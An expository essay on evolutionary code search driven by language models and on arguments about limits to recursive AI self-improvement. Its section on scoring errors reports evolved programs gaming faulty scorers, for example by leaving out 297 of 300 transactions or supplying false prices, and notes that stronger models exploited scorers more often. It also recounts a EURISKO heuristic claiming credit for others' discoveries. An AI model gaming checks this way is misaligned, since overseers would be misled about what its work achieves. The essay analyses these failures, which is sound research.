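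AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than the 49 needed by the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve evolved the search program that found it. The new method works for real and complex numbers and can be applied recursively to multiply larger matrices, and it was the first improvement in 56 years among methods that do both. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

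AlphaEvolve also improved software and hardware that Google uses. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), one evolved scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Another change sped up a key operation in training Gemini by 23% and cut total training time by 1%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, so this change slightly sped up the training of the kind of model the search relies on.

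Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published in May, reports that engineers routinely use the system to design Google's AI chips, and that it has helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release of AlphaEvolve to Google's cloud customers, and general release followed in July 2026. The open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine problems.

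People still have to decide what the search should reward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. A language model can make better edits, but the search can still select the wrong ones if the score is misleading.

### Experiments between trials

Newer systems let the model test ideas before it submits a program for scoring. In AgenticEvolve, a language-model agent runs each island and can write and run its own experiments. Peng and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve and with a version that couldn't run experiments, using three models on two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs. In five of the six combinations of model and task, AgenticEvolve needed no more than 20 formal evaluations to match the final result of a 180-step OpenEvolve run. However,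 because of its experiments, AgenticEvolve used several times as much computation as the version without them.

On another task, finding the formula behind a set of data, the agents' experiments got them around a local optimum. The correct formula for one dataset was

growth = P(a + bP + c·sin ωt),

where P is the size of a population, t is time, and the other letters are constants to fit. The standard fitting routine settled on a wrong value of ω. The correct formula therefore scored little better than always predicting the average, and selection would normally have discarded it. The agents instead tried many values of ω and fitted the other constants separately for each. Two of the three islands submitted the correct formula on their first attempt. Without experiments, the first island to find it needed 107 submissions.

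AgenticEvolve found the form of 11 of the 12 formulas in this test, in some cases with negligible extra terms. The version without experiments found six, and PySR, a GP system, found one. Each method had only one run per formula, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

### When the model repeats itself

A better source of edits can also make a search get stuck in a new way. GP's random mutation gives a very wide range of changes some chance of occurring, while a language model concentrates its probability on changes that its training and the prompt make likely. This raises p when a useful edit is among them, but p can be close to zero when none is, even if a better program is only one small change away.

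In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured how much variety language models produce without selection. They used a small language for steering an agent around a grid, much like the language in the Santa Fe ant problem. They gave a model a program and asked it to make a change. Any valid program it returned became the next parent, and they repeated this for 300 steps.

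Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs and skeletons in each chain. A skeleton keeps a program's structure but replaces its specific actions, directions, sensors and logical operators with general labels. Changing a left turn to a right turn makes a new program with the same skeleton.

The main experiment ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, made the mutations. In 87% of the chains, it produced fewer than 20 distinct skeletons in 300 steps, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a skeleton already visited. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. Classical GP mutation, with a limit on tree depth, showed no comparable convergence.

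The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran four of the wordings 30 times each from one starting program. The table gives the average number of different programs and skeletons per chain, with GP's averages from the main experiment for comparison:

| Source of mutations | Programs | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Classical GP | 270 | 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
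| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

Requests for small changes do not seem to fully explain the repetition, because wordings with similar meanings often gave very different results. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with extra reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Repetition was therefore common but not inevitable. The comparison covered seven models, most of them small, with only one chain for each combination of model and wording.

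The experiment also withheld much of the information that a real search gives a model. The prompt contained only the current program, with no goal, score or record of earlier attempts, so the model couldn't tell when it was returning to an old program. AlphaEvolve's prompts include earlier programs and their scores. A random mutation can easily produce a new structure that is useless, so more variety doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Gurkan and colleagues didn't measure what the programs did, and they leave open how selection would affect the repetition and whether it also occurs in ordinary programming languages.

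### What happens in real runs

*EvoTrace*, a dataset of recorded searches, shows that repetition also occurs with selection and in ordinary programming languages. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs, each 100 steps long, of four systems, including OpenEvolve. The runs used five language models and covered 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests.

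In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. A deleted line typically returned after five steps. Some of these returns may have usefully undone bad changes, but part of the search effort still went to retrying old code.

Pelleriti and colleagues also used a language model to sort the edits into nine types. Its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 200 edits. The most common type was a change to numerical constants, such as a step size or the number of attempts. The types most likely to raise the score were rarer:

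- Edits that brought in an outside library had 3.58 times the odds of raising the score, although this was the one type that the model labelled unreliably.
- Edits that made the program more efficient had 1.61 times the odds.
- Edits that changed the program's overall design had 1.55 times the odds.

Changing constants wasn't useless. Such edits were more common among the steps that set a new best score than among edits in general.

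The best final program was a median of six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contest tasks, so most of the 100 steps went into branches that contributed nothing to it. This leaves little room for improvements to accumulate, though it isn't necessarily a sign of failure, because any search that tests alternatives will discard most of them.

In another test, Pelleriti and colleagues measured how much of a search's progress in mathematics could come from constants alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure unchanged and adjusted a handful of constants in each using Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to choose which values to try next. With only 24 evaluations per program, tuning improved 22 of the 36. On 15 programs, they compared the result with the best score from the whole evolutionary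 run, and tuning matched or beat it on 13. In the most extreme case, a run had reached 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

In these cases, ordinary tuning could have replaced much of the later search, at least in mathematics, but not the earlier search that produced the programs to tune. The runs were short compared with AlphaEvolve's, which use thousands of model outputs, so longer searches may depend more on structural changes.

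Higher scores on the contest tasks didn't always mean better programs. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

### New structure or new combinations

Some results beat everything known before, which is the strongest evidence that these searches find something new. A model can't have copied a 48-multiplication method from its training data if nobody had found one. It also can't have copied AlphaEvolve's record-setting arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an OpenEvolve-based search to improve bounds on how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without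 containing a forbidden pattern.

A new mathematical object can come from a program made of familiar parts. To find its matrix multiplication method, AlphaEvolve started with a standard gradient-based search and changed how it set its starting values, updated them and measured errors. It added random noise, a penalty on large values, and another penalty that pushed values towards integers or half-integers. Most of these techniques were already common in machine learning, though Novikov and colleagues describe several of AlphaEvolve's ideas as original. The combination took 15 mutations to assemble.

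The Sodarace experiment also supports both readings. The training data for Lehman and colleagues' model contained no Sodaracers, yet the model helped fill an archive with working ones. But in early tests its edits were more useful when the Sodaracers were described in code that looked like ordinary Python. Lehman and colleagues expected GP to keep an advantage on programs very unlike a model's training data, although GP might still be too slow to succeed on them.

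Recombining known techniques can produce real discoveries. Whether a program also needs a new idea matters less for its value than for where a search will stall. If the program being sought combines techniques the model knows, the model may write it in one step, or selection may assemble it over several. If it needs an idea the model almost never proposes, more trials with the same model and similar prompts may help very little. Final scores alone can't show how much selection contributed, because the same model might have found an equally good program in independent attempts.

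## Whether evolution adds anything at equal cost

A language model can often write a good program without evolution. Best-of-N sampling draws N programs for the same task and keeps the best, which makes it random search with a language model as the source of candidates. Evolution adds something only if selecting and revising programs finds a better one than drawing fresh programs from the same model on the same budget.

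The expected cost of the next improvement is again c/p, the cost of a trial divided by its chance of beating the best program so far. If a revision costs six times as much as a fresh program, it has to be more than six times as likely to succeed to be the better choice. A test that gives both methods the same number of programs only shows whether revisions are more likely to succeed by any amount. Because c/p covers only the next improvement, it undervalues a revision that improves nothing itself but makes a later improvement possible.

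### What each program costs

Researchers usually measure the length of a search by the number of proposals, or candidate programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, a proposal uses. They used the logs of 600 runs. Three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) each made 40 runs of 200 iterations on each of five tasks. GPT-5 mini wrote all the programs.

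A proposal took 23,000 tokens on average in OpenEvolve, 27,000 in EvoX and 33,900 in AdaEvolve, while a fresh program took between 4,100 and 6,000. On average, an evolutionary proposal took 5.7 times as many tokens as a fresh program, with the ratio ranging from 4.6 to 7.2 depending on the task. A fresh program needs only the task description as its prompt, while an evolutionary prompt also contains earlier programs, which get longer as the run goes on. Retries and other extra calls to the model add to the tokens used. Comparing the methods by number of calls instead of proposals hardly corrects for this difference, because later calls are longer than early ones.

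Tokens aren't a perfect unit either, because an equal token budget can let fresh sampling spend considerably more money. Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and fresh sampling uses mostly written tokens. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) allowed every search 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem. On a subset of ten problems, fresh sampling (best-of-N) cost $6.11 per problem, while their version of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, cost $3.56.

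### Twenty dollars per problem

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple baselines on nine of the mathematical problems on which Google DeepMind had tested AlphaEvolve. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. The first baseline sampled programs independently. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generated 20 programs per round and started over after ten rounds. Within those ten rounds, each prompt for the next 20 programs included three of the previous programs that had run successfully, chosen at random with no preference for high scores.

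Independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling beat it on four and lost on three. This suggests that seeing earlier programs helps, even if nothing selects the best of them.

The evidence is thin because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem and its results vary between runs. In a separate test on circle packing, which means fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius, it reached its published result in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints. With a bare prompt, it did so in one run of three. The budget was also too small for some problems. On the 11-dimensional sphere problem, ShinkaEvolve found 402 spheres and both baselines found 438, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593, which probably cost much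 more to find.

As in architecture search, the result depended more on how people defined the space of candidates than on the search method. One task was to find a function that makes a certain mathematical bound as low as possible. People had already reached 0.3523 by adjusting the coefficients of a short sum of polynomials. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved this to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed twice as many terms in the sum and rescaled the polynomials to make the calculation more stable. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and the baselines reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large as the previous one.

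### The same number of tokens

Oved and colleagues used their logs to find the best score each evolutionary run had reached after any given number of tokens. They compared this with the expected best of the fresh programs that the same tokens would buy, drawing on a pool of 8,000 attempts per task. The Heilbronn problem asks for points in a triangle, placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. PRISM schedules requests to language models, and Cloudcast plans cheap ways to broadcast data. The table shows how much higher evolution scored than fresh sampling, as a range over the three systems:

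| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Cloudcast | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| PRISM | 0% | 0% |

With equal tokens, evolution gained 5% or less on 12 of the 15 system-task pairs. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem.

Oved and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the advantage of evolution is often an artefact of the accounting. Once they had excluded programs that cheated the scorer, 11 of the 15 gains were already 5% or less when the methods were compared at an equal number of proposals. Comparing them at an equal number of tokens instead reduced the average gain from 9% to 7%.

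They also call their margins lower bounds. The pool of fresh programs limited the comparison to 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs had used. By then fresh sampling had nearly levelled off, while the evolutionary scores were still rising. The last doubling of the number of samples added nothing on circle packing and 3.6% on Cloudcast, the largest such gain.

A small percentage difference can also matter a lot. AlphaEvolve beat the previous best circle packing by raising the sum of the radii from 2.634 to 2.63586, or 0.07%. A 4% gap between evolution and fresh sampling is more than 50 times as large.

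The gain also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution gained 1% to 7% on circle packing and 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem, about the same as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, it gained 30% on average, compared with about 2% for GPT-5 mini on the same nine pairs. On Cloudcast alone, the gain was 53% to 59%.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

Whether an evolutionary budget goes to more runs or longer ones can change which system appears best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used 40 runs of 200 iterations for each system and task to calculate the expected best score for every combination of fewer or shorter runs. With a budget of about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

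Comparing methods on one run each can pick the wrong winner. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with forty, though by less than 1%. This example is more reliable than Cloudcast because the Heilbronn scorer checks the output properly. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last of the three systems with one run and first with forty, but this reversal may not be real. The later token study found that EvoX's top Cloudcast program had misreported its costs, and the two studies seem to share the same runs.

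### Revising without an archive

The evolutionary systems so far combine two things, revising a program and keeping an archive of others. Xu and colleagues separated them on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming-contest problems for which nobody knows an exact solution. Each search could see a program's results on five public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. The main results at 600,000 tokens per problem were:

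| Search | Programs in the prompt | Programs tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | None | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | A parent and others from the archive | 27 | 1402 |
| Independent refinement | At most two, from the current attempt | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | At most two, often starting from the best so far | 41 | 1542 |

Independent refinement writes a program, revises it up to five times using the test results, then starts again from the problem statement. It beat best-of-N by 133 points and ShinkaEvolve by 158. FlashEvolve, the method Xu and colleagues designed, beat the same two methods by 116 and 140 points. In a separate comparison, both refinement methods scored about 200 points more than OpenEvolve. On these problems, revising programs helped, but evolution with an archive did no better than drawing fresh programs, as best-of-N does.

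The tokens used by long prompts explain only part of this. With twice the token budget, ShinkaEvolve tested 47 programs, compared with FlashEvolve's 39 on the original budget, but it still scored 108 points lower because each of its programs improved less on earlier ones.

Refinement's lead over best-of-N is less certain elsewhere. FlashEvolve's lead was too small to be statistically clear on a second benchmark and on ten newer contests. Even on ALE-Bench, much of the lead came from the ten problems the researchers had used while developing the method. The lead averaged 260 points on those problems and 67 on the other 30. The researchers also had to adapt the rival systems themselves, so better-tuned versions of those systems might do better.

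*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested hill climbing, an even simpler search in which a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program in each round. Given the same number of model outputs, hill climbing beat repeated sampling of edits to the original program on circle packing. It also found the best single result on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, but the methods did about equally well on a third problem. After 14 rounds of 512 edits, the circles in its best packing had radii totaling 2.635983, slightly more than AlphaEvolve's. Adding archives, ways to combine programs, and rewards for variety did not help.

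Xu and colleagues found no reliable gain from starting at the best program, but their comparison was with independent refinement, which already revised each program several times. The repeated sampling in the hill-climbing study never built on its own results. Both findings are compatible with a large benefit from the first few revisions and a smaller one from inheriting a long line of them.

In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), evolution did better than prompting alone at writing programs that share out a mobile network's capacity. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs. Prompting alone probably used fewer tokens for the same number of proposals, but its results had already levelled off, so more samples may not have improved them much.

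A search can also use its token budget for longer reasoning about each program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) found that fewer programs with longer reasoning scored higher on circle packing than many programs with brief reasoning, for the same number of tokens.

### How selection spreads scoring errors

The largest apparent success of evolution in the token study came from a faulty scorer. The task was to order 300 transactions, in three groups of 100, so that they finished as quickly as possible. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + total time). The scorer checked that the order was valid for the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 300. One AdaEvolve program scheduled a single transaction from each group and left out the other 297. Its schedule took 46 units of time and scored 21,277, while the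 best complete schedule took 227 and scored 4,386.

With this program included, AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as fresh sampling. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and accepted only complete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02. On Cloudcast, the scorer calculated costs from network data that the program supplied, so a program could lower its calculated cost by supplying false prices.

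Any search that keeps the highest score is likely to find such flaws if it runs for long enough. If one program in a thousand exploits the scorer, a search that tests 200 programs has an 18% chance of finding at least one exploit, and a search that tests 8,000 is almost certain to. Best-of-N has this problem too, but once an exploit has the highest score, evolution also uses it as a parent, and its descendants tend to inherit the exploit. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had its score.

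A better model may make this worse. Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models produced programs that exploited the scorer more often.

Random errors can also make a search's best result look better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues also compared searches for scaffolds, the code around a language model that controls its prompts and calls. Each scaffold answered the 30 questions of a mathematics competition three times. They estimate that it would take more than 60 repetitions to reduce the standard deviation of a scaffold's score to half a percentage point, so with three it is at least 2.2 points. If 50 equally good scaffolds have that much noise in their scores, the highest-scoring one will look about five points better than it is.

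The scaffolds that the searches chose scored over ten points lower on the next year's competition. A simple scaffold that took the most common of several answers dropped about five points, probably because the new questions were harder. Picking scaffolds that had scored well by luck could explain most of the difference. Retesting the promising scaffolds largely fixes this, since a lucky score rarely repeats. An exploit gets the same false score on every test, so catching one requires checking what the program did.

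### A genetic algorithm in the same representation

If evolution succeeds partly because of how people set up the problem, it may not always need a language model to write the changes. A study of quantum error-correcting codes gives an example, but it also shows how much the comparison between evolution with and without a language model depends on the score used.

A quantum code stores k logical qubits in a larger number n of physical ones. Its distance d is the smallest number of physical qubits that an undetected error can affect and still change the stored information. A useful code needs both k and d to be high. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) had language models revise programs that generate whole families of quantum codes. They then ran a classical genetic algorithm on programs of the same kind.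 It randomly altered numbers and loop limits, and randomly copied, removed or reordered blocks of program text.

To compare the methods, they added up the highest k that each found on eight grid sizes:

| Method | Evaluations | Total k |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Language-model search, first run | 213,000 | 704 |
| Language-model search, a later run | 50,000 | 704 |
| Genetic algorithm on the same kind of program | 14,000 | 1,037 |

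The genetic algorithm scored 47% higher than the language models with about a fifteenth of the evaluations used in the first run. Random edits, which take little compute, can therefore beat a language model's edits when a good representation makes high scores easy to reach.

But the total counts only k. The genetic algorithm's codes all had a distance of 2 or less, which is too low to correct even one error, while the language models found codes with a distance of 12. The genetic algorithm had no information about distance, so it couldn't select for it. Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison for this reason, and because the budgets differed. The result doesn't show that a genetic algorithm would find better codes for practical use, or that it would fail to if the score included distance.

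The language models didn't have a reliable score for distance either. The early runs used an estimate that could be far too high. For one code with k = 40 and a true distance of 2, the estimate was still 24 after 150,000 trials. The search later included an exact calculation of distance.

### When iteration pays

Revision is most useful when a good program needs many improvements that the search can make one at a time. Suppose that a fresh program has an even chance of including each of m independent improvements. It includes all of them with probability (1/2)ᵐ, so fresh sampling needs 2ᵐ programs on average. A search that starts with none of them and has an even chance of adding one at each revision needs 2m revisions. At 5,000 tokens for a fresh program and 30,000 for a revision, the average costs are:

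| Improvements needed | Fresh programs | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40,000 tokens | 180,000 tokens |
| 7 | 640,000 | 420,000 |
| 10 | 5.1 million | 600,000 |

Fresh sampling is cheaper when a task needs up to six improvements, and revision is cheaper when it needs seven or more. Oved and colleagues explain their results on the Heilbronn problem similarly: editing a good program keeps improving it, while on their other tasks a fresh program is almost as good and much cheaper. Their results with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that the number of improvements needed also depends on the model, since a stronger first draft leaves fewer to make.

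The example assumes that the search can detect improvements. Feedback can also show the model what to change. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues removed the error messages and the results for individual test cases, leaving only the total score and the number of cases with a valid answer. Independent refinement then fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs in the next revision, down from 52%. Final scores also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

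Detailed feedback can help a search progress even when every program gets the same score. On one ALE-Bench problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of its 18 runs. Each time, the first program it kept as its best failed every public case. Later programs that also failed every case only tied with it, so new attempts kept starting from the same bad program and stopped after two revisions without progress. Best-of-N scored zero on this problem in two of the three batches of runs that included it. Sequential refinement, which used error messages to keep revising a single series of programs and never stopped early, produced valid programs 46% of the time in one batch.

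## The argument from stuck searches to limits on self-improvement

In nearly all the searches described so far, the program that improves has no part in the search. A GP run may evolve a better formula, but the formula doesn't produce the next generation. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), each success could also make the search itself better. Sceptics doubt that this is enough to escape the limits of other searches. Their argument has three premises:

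1. A self-improving system has to search the space of its own designs by trial.
2. Such searches stall at local optima at any affordable cost.
3. No improvement makes the system enough better at searching to offset the rising difficulty of the next one.

If all three are true, self-improvement stalls. Most sceptics have defended only parts of this argument.

### Where the argument comes from

The programmer Hal Finney made an early version of the argument in September 1999, in an email to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. In the email, *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999), he drew lessons from Mike Perry's doctoral experiment of the early 1980s. Perry's programs were problem solvers that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which changes to try. He wrote them in Lisp, the language of much early GP, but didn't use GP to evolve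 them.

Perry describes the experiment in the magazine *Cryonics* (1999). Each problem had a starting object and three programs, which proposed changes to the object, put the result into finished form, and scored it between 0 and 1. A solver could, for example, look for a short route through a set of cities. It could also try to improve a copy of itself, which was scored by its average performance on a set of test problems. When a solver found a better version of itself, Perry had that version try to improve itself. After two or three rounds, the latest solver couldn't find an improvement in the time allowed.

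Finney's first explanation was that the program had reached a local optimum, and the second was that each improvement had made the program more complicated and so harder to improve. Finney defined a change's "intelligence gain" as the increase in the program's intelligence divided by the increase in its complexity. If a program gets 50% smarter and 25% more complicated, the gain is 2, and progress can speed up. If it gets 10% smarter and 20% more complicated, the gain is one half, and progress slows to a stop. Finney didn't conclude that self-improvement must always fail, because Perry's program had few heuristics and a very simple starting point.

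The experiment can't show whether the solver was stuck or just slow. Its main run took 90 minutes on a VAX-11/780, which executed about a million instructions per second. One core of a modern processor can execute the run's roughly five billion instructions in about a second. Perry wondered what a faster computer would do. In a reply to Finney, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) argued that more speed would only have produced the same results sooner, because a limited set of heuristics can make only a limited set of improvements.

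Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, notes that attempts to build self-improving systems had failed for half a century, and that the belief that a system could improve itself indefinitely had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy". Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classes GP as ordinary self-improvement, which soon runs into diminishing returns and is unlikely to turn an algorithm into a fundamentally more capable one. Yampolskiy defines true RSI as a process that keeps getting better at improving itself, which exempts it from these limits, but leaves open whether such a system is possible.

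The philosopher David Thorstad makes the strongest case for the third premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as research goes on, and that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. He is disputing the claim that AI systems will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. Showing that growth will be slower than this claim predicts is easier than showing that it will stop.

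### Reasoning, proof and gradients

GP's failure rates come from random changes. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. Good's machine would work as an engineer does, and Yudkowsky (2013) adds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a rational system would look for ways around an obstacle and put its effort where it expects the highest return.

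Reasoning can replace many trials. A programmer who notices that a loop repeats the same calculation on every pass can move the calculation out of the loop and confirm the gain with one test. But reasoning rarely removes the need for trials. Even for Karpathy's coding agent, only about one change in 35 helped.

A system could also rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful, as does the Gödel machine that Schmidhuber (2020) describes in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn*. The proof has to cover the alternative of continuing to look for a different rewrite, so Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't settle for a local optimum. This guarantee extends only to what the machine can prove from its built-in assumptions about its hardware and its task. Finding a proof is also a search, and it may take far too long. Another contributor to the 1999 discussion had complained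 that provably optimal searches in general may be "infinitely slow".

Gradients are the most practical alternative to blind trial. Schmidhuber treats a neural network's weights as its program, so a gradient gives a direction in which to look for a better program. Nearly all current AI systems learn this way. Gradients work less well for the parts of a system that don't vary smoothly, such as its source code or the choice of training data.

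*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that intelligence can plan ahead and jump gaps that stop evolution, but argues that truly new discoveries still depend on luck. That may be right, and any self-improving system will probably have to test many ideas that fail. But the argument from GP also requires that reasoned changes succeed about as rarely as random ones, and the success rates of language models are already evidence against that.

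### Which changes a system can make

As the exclusive-or example showed, whether a design is a local optimum depends on the changes a search can make. In a self-improving system, the design determines which changes the system can think of. An improvement can therefore remove a local optimum by letting the system think of new changes. In a second reply to Finney, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a system unable to think its way out of a local optimum probably doesn't understand its own design well enough to improve it at all.

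Finney had anticipated this. People can easily see what Perry's program was missing, but they may have blind spots of their own, and a more intelligent system might too. The claim that better systems will have better ways of changing themselves also has a gap. If the current version can't find any improvement, it never becomes the better system that would have those new ways of changing itself, unless it gets help from outside, such as more computing time, new data or an idea from a person.

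A program can improve itself without gaining new ways to improve. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is then applied to its own code. As an illustration, it might gain 20% in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second and nothing after a few more. The gains stop because the faster version can only make the same kinds of optimizations as the original, and it soon runs out of places to make them.

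A language model starts with a much wider range of possible changes because it has learned from a great deal of human code and research. It may still keep returning to the same few, as the experiments on repeated mutations showed. Whether it gets stuck depends on whether its improvements let it propose new kinds of changes or only let it work through the same ones faster.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's work shows how hard it can be to improve the process that generates changes. His 1970s program AM explored elementary mathematics, using heuristics that suggested which concepts to define, which experiments to perform and which results were interesting. AM eventually stopped making progress because it couldn't find powerful new heuristics for the areas of mathematics it had opened up. In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes a successor that could also invent heuristics, by treating them as another subject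 to explore.

Lenat and Brown (1983) report in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this was much harder than they had expected. They traced the difference to how AM represented its concepts. AM stored each one as a short Lisp function, and Lisp's basic operations are close to those of mathematics, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. For example, a function that tests whether two lists are equal compares their first elements, then repeats the test on the rest of each list. Deleting the comparison leaves a function that tests whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number.

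In other words, AM's representation had high locality. Heuristics didn't fit it as well because they took much more Lisp code to write, and a small change to that code usually produced nonsense. Lenat therefore broke each heuristic into many short parts with specific roles, so that changing one part was again likely to give something sensible. EURISKO then had some successes, such as designing the fleets with which Lenat won the American championship of a space-combat game in 1981 and 1982, although he regularly reviewed its results and steered it away from dead ends.

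Scoring the heuristics was also a problem. One of EURISKO's heuristics reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable, so it got credit for other heuristics' work without contributing anything.

Yudkowsky attributed EURISKO's stall, like that of Perry's solver, to its limited set of heuristics. Lenat and Brown wrote that the representation also mattered because it determined how often a change to a heuristic made sense, and Lenat had to redesign the representation by hand. EURISKO's ability to improve itself therefore depended on a part of the system that it couldn't redesign.

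### Evolving the method of evolution

In his 1987 thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying GP to itself, which he called meta-evolution. One population of programs would solve the problem, a second would alter the programs in the first, a third would alter those in the second, and so on. The thesis drew partly on EURISKO. Its abstract reports experiments only for a different proposal, a small programming language that could extend itself. Those experiments produced no concrete case of self-reference, and Schmidhuber conceded in the abstract that the computers available were clearly too weak. The thesis therefore gives no evidence on whether meta-evolution works or stalls.

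The amount of computation required is an obvious difficulty. Suppose it takes 100 children to judge a mutation method. Judging a program that creates mutation methods then takes 100 methods with 100 children each, or 10,000 trials, and judging a program one level above that takes a million.

In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, Edmonds tested a version with one extra level. A population of 200 evolving operators altered a population of 600 programs, and a fixed set of ordinary operators altered the evolving ones. The programs had to compute the parity of four bits. The first trials failed because the evolving operators destroyed variety in the main population. Operators equivalent to half of an ordinary crossover lowered scores by about 2% on average but preserved variety. So the operators with the best immediate results were not necessarily the best for the search.

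After changing the language in which the operators evolved, Edmonds compared the best of six runs with the best of six runs of ordinary GP:

| | Evolving operators | Ordinary GP |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 36 | 93 |
| Evaluations, including those of operators | 28,800 | 55,800 |
| Running time | 1,050 minutes | 2,380 minutes |

The extra level roughly halved the computation needed, even counting the operators' own evaluations. Edmonds describes these runs as typical, but six are too few to be sure. The method was also fragile, because the evolving operators made programs grow very quickly, and progress stopped once the programs reached a depth limit of 14. A search can therefore improve its own operators, but this experiment gives no sign that such gains would compound, because the top level stayed fixed.

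### Rising difficulty against rising ability

A simple model shows what the third premise requires. Suppose that each improvement is r times harder to find than the one before, and that each improvement makes the system s times better at finding the next. If the first takes time T, the nth takes

T · (r/s)ⁿ⁻¹.

With r = 2 and a first wait of one month, the waits are:

| Improvement | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 3 |
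|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 16 months | 3 months | 6 days |
| 10th | 43 years | 13 months | 19 hours |
| 20th | 44,000 years | 20 years | 20 minutes |
| Total for all 20 | 87,000 years | 79 years | just under 3 months |

When s is 1.5, each wait is a third longer than the last, so progress slows down but doesn't stop. After 79 years, the system would be about 3,300 times better at finding improvements than at the start. When s is 3, each wait is a third shorter than the last, and the total wait never exceeds three months, however many improvements there are. Progress speeds up only when s is larger than r, which is close to Finney's test of whether the intelligence gain exceeds 1.

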